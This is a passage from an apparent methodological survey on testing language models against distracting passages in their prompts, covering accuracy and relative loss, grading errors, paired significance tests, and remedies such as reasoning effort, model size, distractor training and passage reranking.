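Accuracy loss and relative loss can rank two models differently. In *Lost in the Noise*, which uses relative loss for its headline results, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the SealQA question set fell from 60.4% to 37.6% when the prompt included a generated distractor. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 36.0% to 21.1%. The larger model lost more points (22.8 against 14.9), but the smaller one lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy (41% against 38%).

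Both orders are valid. The loss in percentage points is more useful to someone running a service, who cares about the number of extra failures. Relative loss is better for measuring how fragile a model's correct answers are, because a model that starts at 36% can't lose more than 36 points. Relative loss works poorly for multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%. Averaging over several datasets can also exaggerate it. Publishing A₀ and A₁ lets readers calculate either loss.

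People choosing a model should look mainly at A₁. In Amiraz and colleagues' experiment with the gold passage, Falcon-3-7B was the most accurate of seven models when there was no distractor (84.1%) but fourth when there was a hard one (73.3%). Llama-3.3-70B moved from fourth (81.1%) to first (75.2%).

The distracting effect can conflict with both losses. As described earlier, Falcon-3-3B looks extraordinarily distractible by this measure. Yet it lost 11.4 points when a hard distractor was placed beside the gold passage, about the same as the two other models of its size, Qwen-2.5-3B (11.5) and Llama-3.2-3B (11.1). The comparison is rough if each model's own scores decided which passages counted as hard, because nearly every passage would then have counted as hard for Falcon-3-3B. The distracting effect is better used only to rank passages, as Amiraz and colleagues do.

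Cao and colleagues use the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which a model does at least as well with retrieved documents as without them. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all scored above 75% on this measure and two related ones. The retrieved documents were ordinary search results, many of them useful, so the figures don't contradict tests with deliberately misleading passages.

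The no-degradation rate also has a high minimum for models with low accuracy. When answers are scored as right or wrong, documents can only do harm on questions that the model would otherwise get right. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly without documents can't score below 80%, and one that is always wrong scores 100%. Cao and colleagues recognise this problem and multiply their combined robustness score by the model's average accuracy. But a product of 0.54 could mean robustness of 0.9 and accuracy of 0.6, or the reverse. Irankhah and Arif instead divide the number of correct answers lost by the number that were correct at first, which is easier to interpret.

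### Mistakes in grading

All of these scores depend on a person or program determining what answer each reply gives. For free-form answers, the simplest method is to search the reply for the text of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues checked this method on 200 HotpotQA replies and found that it wrongly failed 36 (18%). Typical cases were "three" for "3" and "William Jefferson Clinton" for "Bill Clinton".

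If a text search misses the same share of correct answers in both conditions, the accuracy loss shrinks by that share and the relative loss stays the same. It is a more serious problem if the search's error rate differs between the conditions. A distractor may lead a model to write longer and more cautious answers, which are more likely to contain the expected words. A text search would also accept the wrong answer "Erving was born in Baltimore, not New York City", because it contains the right city.

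Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the replies. They checked 100 judgements on each of four question sets and found 17 correct replies that the judge had rejected, or 4.25% of the 400. Some of the 400 replies were presumably wrong, so the judge must have rejected somewhat more than 4.25% of the correct ones. They do not report how many wrong replies the judge accepted, although those errors matter at least as much in a distractor test.

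Cao and colleagues combine the two methods. They use a text search to accept any reply that contains the correct answer, then send the rest to three judges from different companies, who decide by majority. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.8% of the replies on average. This agreement is reassuring, but the judges can make the same mistake, and they don't review replies that the text search wrongly accepted.

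In Wu and colleagues' study, as mentioned earlier, the automatic matching of free answers agreed with people on 97% of 300 replies. The effect of the nine or so errors depends on their direction. If f is the share of harmless replies that the matcher wrongly labels as switches, and t is the share of true switches that it catches, then

measured switch rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 2%, t at 97% and f at 3%, the measured rate would be 4.9%, and more than half of the replies counted as switches would be false positives. Wu's matcher probably did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured rate on EntityQuestions was 0.6%, so f can hardly have been above 0.6% there. Most of the nine errors were probably missed switches or confusions between the other options. Testers can avoid this guesswork by reporting each kind of error separately and, when the matcher labels only a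 few dozen replies as switches, by having people read them all.

The judge should receive the question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the distractor, which could mislead it too. It also shouldn't be told which condition the reply came from. Ning's judge received neither the passages nor the condition, though it compared answers with one another rather than with a correct answer. A judge from another company agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,400 comparisons.

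The standard for a correct answer can greatly change the measured failure rate. For one set of HotpotQA questions, Irankhah and Arif found that new search systems lost 1.9% to 2.4% of earlier successes if one useful passage was enough, and 12.3% to 17.3% if the system had to find all of them. Before seeing the results of a distractor test, the tester should similarly decide whether "New York" is close enough to "New York City", and how to score a reply that names both the right city and a wrong one.

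### Sample size and the paired test

Even with perfect grading, a score from a sample of questions is uncertain. For a share p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The usual formula for the margin fails for very small shares. If the model switches its answer on 2 of 200 questions, for example, the formula gives a range that extends below zero. The Wilson interval, which Irankhah and Arif use for their rates, gives 0.3% to 3.6%.

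Gao and colleagues tested each long-prompt setting with 200 questions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.0% to 85.5% with the first 1% of distractors, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The fall from 87.0% to 72.5% with 10% of distractors is 29 questions, which is much less likely to be chance. Their drop ratio divides one uncertain difference by another, so its second decimal place means very little.

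The margin for a single score isn't the right test for a loss, because the same questions appear in both conditions. In the invented table above, treating the two accuracies as separate samples gives a loss of 7 points with a margin of 8, so the true loss could be zero. A paired calculation uses the number of answers lost, R, and gained, F:

margin for the net change = 1.96 × √(R + F − (R − F)² / n)

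With R = 24 and F = 10, the margin is about 11 questions, or 5.6 points. The loss is between 1.4 and 12.6 points, a range that excludes zero.

The matching significance test is McNemar's test. It ignores the 166 questions whose result stayed the same and gives the probability that the other 34 would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10 if each were a fair coin toss. That probability is 2.4%. If the model had lost 14 answers and gained none, the net loss would be the same but the probability would be about 0.01%.

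*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a smaller example, in which one method beats another on 8 of 20 items and loses on 1. Although the difference is 35 points, the test uses only the nine items where the methods differ, and the probability is 3.9%. With fewer than six changed answers, the probability can't fall below the usual 5% threshold, even if all the changes are in the same direction. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models with complete, incomplete, conflicting and missing context, and ran no test in the conditions that had fewer than five changed answers.

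Pairing also saves money. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that McNemar's test was typically 2.15 times as efficient as a formula for separate samples. For a distractor test, a rough guide to the number of questions is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which the result changes in either direction and δ is the true loss. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level. If 10% of results change and the true loss is 3 points, the test needs about 870 questions. A set of 200 questions would usually miss a loss of that size.

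Repeated prompts don't count as extra questions. Running 200 questions with the passages in five different orders produces 1,000 replies, but the five replies to the Erving question are closely related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends formulas that account for such clusters, and according to evalci, the corrected uncertainty can be more than three times the naive figure. As a simple alternative, Ning draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each one together, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting scores shows the uncertainty.

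Questions built from triples can also form a less obvious kind of cluster, in which they share a wrong target. If the recipe for choosing wrong targets returns the passage about Bonaparte for 30 birthplace questions, all 30 will have Baltimore as the wrong target, and a model that tends to answer "Baltimore" will fail many of them together. The tester should then draw all the questions with the same wrong target as one group.

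## Whether reasoning, size, instructions or training reduce distraction

A tester can also use distractors to check whether a change reduces distraction, by running the same questions before and after it. Wu and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt contained seven passages: five distractors (one from each Wikipedia grade and one of each of the three generated kinds), the model's own background text, and a gold passage.

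1. They ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step", which makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then chose the wrong target more often.
2. They added "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", the instruction that Shi's group had used for arithmetic. The model chose the wrong target slightly less often.
3. They added worked examples in which every passage had the label "relevant" or "irrelevant". The model chose the wrong target more often.

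The third result is weak evidence against labelled examples in general, because the printed example has a fault. The question is where the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner was born, but the first passage labelled "relevant" describes London's landmarks and its role in finance, and the printed text breaks off without mentioning Turner. If the prompt used the same shortened text, it taught the model to treat a general description of a city as evidence about a birthplace. The Erving distractors include that kind of text, in a paragraph about Baltimore's population.

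### How reasoning went wrong at Åkerö Castle

The question "Who founded Åkerö Castle?" is the clearest example of step-by-step reasoning making things worse. All five distractors point to the commander Carl Gustaf Wrangel. According to the gold passage, Carl Gustaf Tessin bought the estate in 1748, had the old buildings demolished and commissioned a new house. The model's background text wrongly credits Axel Oxenstierna with building the castle.

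With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Oxenstierna. When it reasoned step by step, it rejected Oxenstierna because he had built the castle but perhaps not founded it, and Tessin because he bought the estate much later. It then chose Wrangel, whose only qualification was his involvement with many Swedish estates. The model applied a strict standard to the two candidates with some evidence behind them and hardly any standard to Wrangel. Given both the instruction and the labelled examples, it chose Wrangel again without giving a reason.

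But Oxenstierna was also the wrong answer. The misrepresentation ratio counts the plain prompt as a success and the other two as failures, although all three answers were incorrect. In the "success", the model repeated its own mistake despite having the gold passage. The question is also awkward, because the estate dates back to the Middle Ages and Tessin founded only the present house, so rejecting him wasn't absurd. The case shows one way reasoning can lead to the wrong target, but a single awkward question is too little evidence to judge how often this happens.

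### NoisyBench

GPT-3.5 Turbo had no special training in reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* tests seven models that do, on a benchmark called NoisyBench, which combines 11 existing datasets:

| Type of task | Datasets | Hard distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering from documents | SealQA, MultihopRAG, MuSiQue | Misleading documents supplied with the datasets |
| Reasoning | BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (science) | Generated documents on related concepts |
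| Alignment | Two sets on self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ (social bias) | Generated text on a similar theme |
| Tool use | TauBench (customer service for a shop and an airline) | Generated text about similar requests |

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: with no distractor, with random documents, with random conversations between other people and a chatbot, and with a hard distractor. Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens, so the benchmark tests models on long prompts as well as misleading ones.

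Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the generated distractors. Its prompt, described earlier, was to write a long document that makes a problem harder without changing its answer. It was also one of the seven models tested, and it made the final judgment on answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong.

Two further checks by Gemini removed 2.7% of the questions. One was whether the distractor is the same type of thing as the correct answer, such as a date if the answer is a date, and the other was whether the distractor is false. This wording suits the wrong options in a multiple-choice question but not passages, because a 12,000-token document isn't the same type of thing as a date, and a good distractor passage may be entirely true.

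Some faulty examples seem to have passed or escaped these checks. One question asks who has won the most Grammy awards for album of the year. The "distractor" supplied with the dataset includes a forum post naming Taylor Swift, with four wins, and a list naming the sound engineer Serban Ghenea, with five. The forum post states a false answer outright, and the list appears to give the correct one.

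The bias questions have a different problem. One introduces two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. But according to the model's written reasoning, the distractor told a story in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view, which is weak evidence that the answer is Noor. A generator can easily spoil this kind of question by writing about the same people, because the correct answer depends on the prompt containing no evidence for either person.

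### The 80% figure

*Lost in the Noise* reports that the performance of state-of-the-art models falls by "up to 80%". That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose overall score fell by 80.6% with hard distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 38.3%.

The size of these losses depends on how the benchmark combines its 11 scores. It uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

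H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero has a large reciprocal, so it can dominate the harmonic mean. The small DeepSeek model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of its other ten scores with hard distractors add up to 0.49. Leaving out the shop tasks would reduce the loss in the harmonic mean from 80.6% to 51%.

With the ordinary mean of all 11 published scores, the losses are smaller for every model:

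| Model | No distractor | Hard distractor | Loss in ordinary mean | Loss in harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% | 80.6% |

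A loss of 21% to 45% is still large. The ordinary mean is also imperfect, because the datasets use different scoring rules. On most of them, a model gets credit if at least one of several attempts is right. On the customer service tasks, every attempt has to succeed, which magnifies any relative decline. If each task had four attempts, for example, a fall in the single-attempt success rate from 56% to 30% would lower the score from about 10% to 0.8%.

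The drop in scores also varied widely by dataset and model, which averages don't show. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed on SealQA (65.6 to 64.0) and fell only a little on competition mathematics (87.7 to 83.2). On MultihopRAG it fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b's score fell only from 77.0 to 72.4.

Differences in the set-up may explain some of this. *Lost in the Noise* gives two MultihopRAG scores for Qwen3-30B with hard distractors and no extra training: 28.0 in the main results and 61.0 in the comparison of remedies. This unexplained gap makes it unwise to draw strong conclusions from the ranking of models on this dataset.

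The text also wrongly attributes two large drops on the bias questions to random distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, but the table lists both lower scores under hard distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random conversations, 84.0 and 85.0. Random text therefore lowered their scores on these questions by 4 to 10 points.

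The broader claim that random text gets past a model's safety training is also doubtful. In a separate experiment with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0% when the prompt included random documents, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9%.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

To analyze reasoning length, the researchers had each model answer every question five times. They sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on MuSiQue and the shop tasks. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset in the comparison.

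This design is better than comparing long and short answers across different questions, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes. But it doesn't establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A distractor may confuse the model first, and that confusion may make it reason for longer before it settles on an answer.

A second analysis groups questions by how similar the added text is to the question. When the added text was more similar, models wrote more and were right less often, while its length had little effect on the length of the reasoning. This suggests that the models put their effort into checking text that looked useful. However, the groups mix random documents, conversations and hard distractors, so they differ in more than similarity.

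The direct test is to set the amount of reasoning beforehand. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) does this with medical questions and text that asserts a false premise with apparent authority. These are counterfactual passages, so the results bear only indirectly on distractors:

| Model | Change in reasoning effort | Accuracy without misleading text | Share of cases in which the text misled the model |
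| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 74.9% to 81.3% | 39.6% to 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 83.1% to 83.5% | 61.7% to 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Increased to medium | 71.0% to 77.6% | 37.5% to 54.0% |

More reasoning also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, as it did GPT-5.4, lowering the rate at which it was misled from 42.6% to 39.9%. More reasoning therefore helped two models a little and hurt the other two, one of them badly. It made Flash-Lite better at medicine but also easier to mislead, which would be missed if the model were tested only without misleading text.

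A distractor test should therefore include at least two levels of reasoning effort, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. It should also include any tools the finished system will use. In the NoisyBench experiments, giving models tools such as a search function and a calculator improved performance when there were no distractors but worsened it when there were. The researchers suggest that the models relied too heavily on the tools' output and carried early mistakes into later steps.

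### Larger models

NoisyBench compares Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Distractors generally hurt the performance of larger models less, with the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters performed almost identically.

Amiraz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put a hard distractor beside the gold passage. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 11.1 points, the 8-billion model lost 6.7 and the 70-billion model lost 5.9. The three models come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so training may account for some of the differences. The DERELAB results described earlier show a larger benefit from size, since moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut wrong changes of answer on the easier problems by more than half.

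Larger models also store more facts, which alone can make them look less distractible. Testers can control for this by comparing small and large models only on questions that both answered correctly and consistently without passages.

### Training on distractors

Wu and colleagues used 100 of their cases to test Llama2-13B and RetRobust, a version of it that Yoran's group had fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to cope with irrelevant passages. The original model chose the wrong target in 61 cases and RetRobust in 25, a difference far too large to be chance. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often either model chose "I'm not sure", so RetRobust may have become more cautious as well as better at judging relevance.

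In a more informative experiment, Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models in three ways, using 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. One training set used the top search results, and another used the top results after reranking. The third used hard distractors, collected with all of their retrieval and generation methods. Half of its examples combined a gold passage with the four most distracting passages, and the other half contained only distractors.

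These are the percentages of correct answers for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Question set | No gold passage: untrained | No gold passage: reranked results | No gold passage: hard distractors | Gold passage: untrained | Gold passage: reranked results | Gold passage: hard distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
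| PopQA | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQA | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when no gold passage was present. With a gold passage, the larger model scored up to 3.9 points lower than after training on reranked results, though still higher than with no training. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had a smaller disadvantage. Even with a gold passage present, it scored highest after training on hard distractors on three of the four question sets.

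When no passage contains the answer, models can answer correctly only from memory, so the training seems to have taught them to ignore useless passages and rely on what they remember. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model is meant to use its own knowledge. The training also rewards the lucky guesses that Sun's group wanted to discourage. Even after training, the larger model failed to give the correct answer to 68% of the Natural Questions items without a gold passage, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of these failures were refusals.

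Part of the gain may come from the mix of examples rather than the difficulty of the distractors. Half of the examples in the hard training set had no gold passage. The published accuracies imply that only about 31% lacked one in the ordinary and reranked parts of the Natural Questions test, and the training sets made in those ways presumably had a similar share. A fairer comparison would use the same share in all three training sets.

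Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Robustness Live?* that a model needs two separate skills. It must decline to answer when the passages are useless, and extract the evidence when it lies among noise. Their method, NeuRIT, trains these skills in turn. It first identifies one small group of artificial neurons that responds to relevant passages and another that responds to irrelevant ones. It then trains the second group so that the model ends its reply at once when the passages are irrelevant. Finally, it trains both groups and three layers of the network so that the model summarises only the useful evidence.

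NeuRIT averaged 66.3% on seven question sets, compared with 60.1% for a standard model and 56.1% for RetRobust. RetRobust's low score suggests that a model can resist distractors well and still be a poor choice overall. The comparison doesn't show that robustness training reduced RetRobust's accuracy, because RetRobust is built on Llama 2 and the others may be built on newer models. The passages all came from searches, and the scores don't measure how often a model followed a distractor.

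### A reward for finding the useful text

The NoisyBench researchers also compared several remedies on three open models. One was ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. Two others used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The simpler version based the reward mainly on the final answer. The other, called RARE, added a reward when the model quoted or paraphrased helpful information from the prompt in a marked part of its reply. A second model judged this by comparing that part with a reference text.

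These are the ordinary means of the 11 scores with hard distractors:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Changed prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for the answer and useful text (RARE) | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, perhaps because it damaged their existing reasoning skills. Reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models considerably. The extra reward for useful text added only 1.9 to 2.7 points over rewarding the answer alone, far less than the reported 306% increase for the DeepSeek model might suggest. That percentage uses the harmonic mean and compares RARE with no training.

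The idea behind RARE is still sensible. A model can get the right answer from memory or by luck, so rewarding only right answers does little to teach it which text is useful.

Models trained with RARE also scored higher when there was no distractor. Some of the improvement is therefore general skill. To isolate the effect on distraction, the tester needs all four scores, with and without the distractor, before and after training:

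reduction in distraction = (A₀ − A₁) before − (A₀ − A₁) after

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 85% without distractors and from 60% to 65% with them. The model is more accurate, but distractors still lower its accuracy by 20 points, so training has not reduced distraction.

### When a model learns the generator's habits

A model can also do well after training because it has learned to recognise the test's distractors by some accidental feature. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, show this neatly with AddSent, which puts its misleading sentence at the end of a paragraph. They trained the same model with the added sentence in different places and then tested it with the sentence at the end or the start. These are the F1 scores:

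| Place of the distractor in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distractors in training | 42.5 | 41.5 |
| Always last | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Always first | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| Always in the middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

When the distractor always came last in training, the model learned that the last sentence never contains the answer. Testing it on the same layout would make the problem look nearly solved, but moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by more than 27 points. Placing the distractor at random positions in training fixed this but lowered the score on the original layout by about three points.

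Jia and Liang had changed the distractor's position and the list of fake answers together, so their results couldn't show which mattered more. Wang and Bansal separated the two changes. With distractors in random places, a model trained on AddSent's fixed list of fake answers scored 73.7 when the test used a new list, and one trained on varied answers scored 77.1. The model had relied much more on position than on the fake answers.

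Passages from modern generators have subtler patterns. Two of the anecdotes that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Wu and colleagues, one about Erving and one about *The Man*, begin with "There's an interesting anecdote that". The one about Åkerö Castle begins with "There is an intriguing anecdote". A model trained on a few thousand such passages might learn to ignore anything that opens this way. It would then pass a test made with the same generator, but an ordinary newspaper article about Erving's visit to Baltimore would mislead it as easily as before.

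NoisyBench's training experiments are open to this objection because the researchers used the same procedure to make the hard distractors for training and for the test. They checked that the two sets weren't too similar, and found an average similarity of 31.4% between the hard distractors. But that measure mainly compares the texts' topics, so it can miss a shared style. Amiraz and colleagues' results are more convincing because their trained models also improved on the parts of the test that used ordinary search results, where there was no generator whose style they could have learned.

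The simplest precaution is to use different models to write the training and test material. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* when they trained a system to cope with misleading questions, such as "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" Qwen3-32B rewrote the training questions, and GPT-4o rewrote the test questions. Liu, Yan and colleagues left the passages unchanged, but using separate models would also suit distractors.

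The test distractors should differ from the training distractors in kind, not just in who wrote them. If the training set consists of linkages and anecdotes, the test should also include comparisons or passages about another year. The wrong answers should differ too, so that the model can't just learn to avoid "Baltimore". A sample of real search results is a useful final check because most systems will face them.

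### Removing passages before the model answers

An operator can try to keep distractors out of the model's prompt instead of making the model more resistant to them. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a language model score each retrieved passage and passed only the five highest-scoring passages to the model that wrote the answer. In the simplest version, the scoring model rated each passage's relevance once, from 0 to 5.

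To see how the kind of unwanted passage matters, they took 500 questions from TriviaQA and combined up to five passages of evidence with five others. The others were either generated passages that supported a plausible wrong answer or evidence borrowed from different questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did both the scoring and the answering. These are its percentages of correct answers:

| Method of choosing five passages | With generated passages | With other questions' passages |
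| --- | --- | --- |
| First five, no scoring | 41.6 | 71.4 |
| One relevance score each | 47.8 | 78.2 |
| One score for general quality each | 51.4 | 77.2 |
| Average of three quality scores each | 51.0 | 76.8 |

Scoring the passages helped with both borrowed and generated distractors, but repeating the scoring didn't help further. Passages borrowed from other questions were easy to distinguish from real evidence. Scoring raised the share of real evidence among the chosen passages from under half to about three quarters. Generated passages were harder to distinguish, and even with the best method, accuracy was more than 25 points lower than with borrowed ones.

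Neither group consists of distractors in the strict sense. The generated passages assert a wrong answer, so they are counterfactual, and the borrowed ones are close to random passages. A true account of Erving's game in Baltimore would probably fall between the two. It is on topic, so it might score high enough on relevance to be kept, but it doesn't state a birthplace, so a careful judge could reject it. The modest open models that Wang and colleagues tested often failed to reject such passages.

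The benefit also depends on how many passages fit in the prompt. On another set of questions, with conflicting web pages, relevance scoring raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 7.6 points when the prompt had room for only three passages. When it had room for ten, nearly all the passages fit, so scoring could only change their order, and the gain shrank to 1.3 points.

### Newer models

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with high reasoning effort. The questions concern facts that change quickly. These are its scores as the added documents became more misleading, with and without reranking:

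| Documents in the prompt | No reranking | With reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold passages only | 70.8 | – |
| Outdated documents added | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Outdated and irrelevant documents added | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| Republished and fabricated documents added as well | 43.1 | 40.3 |
| The same documents without their web addresses | 34.0 | 33.3 |

Despite its strong reasoning, this model lost about 15 points when given outdated and irrelevant documents, none of them fabricated. Some of that loss may come from the longer prompt, and an outdated document can reasonably support an old answer, so distraction in the strict sense accounts for only part of the loss.

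Reranking lowered the score slightly in every condition. This fits the earlier finding that passages without the answer are especially misleading near the top of a reranked list. If the reranker only changed the order of the documents, the drop also fits the small gain that Lee and colleagues measured when everything fitted in the prompt. Showing the web addresses was more useful, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9 points with the same documents. Testers who strip the sources from their passages may therefore make a model look more distractible than it would be in use.

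GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its 15-point loss does not predict how much these newer models would lose. In the medical results, even models of the same generation responded to extra reasoning in opposite ways, so measuring how distractible a newer model is requires testing that model.
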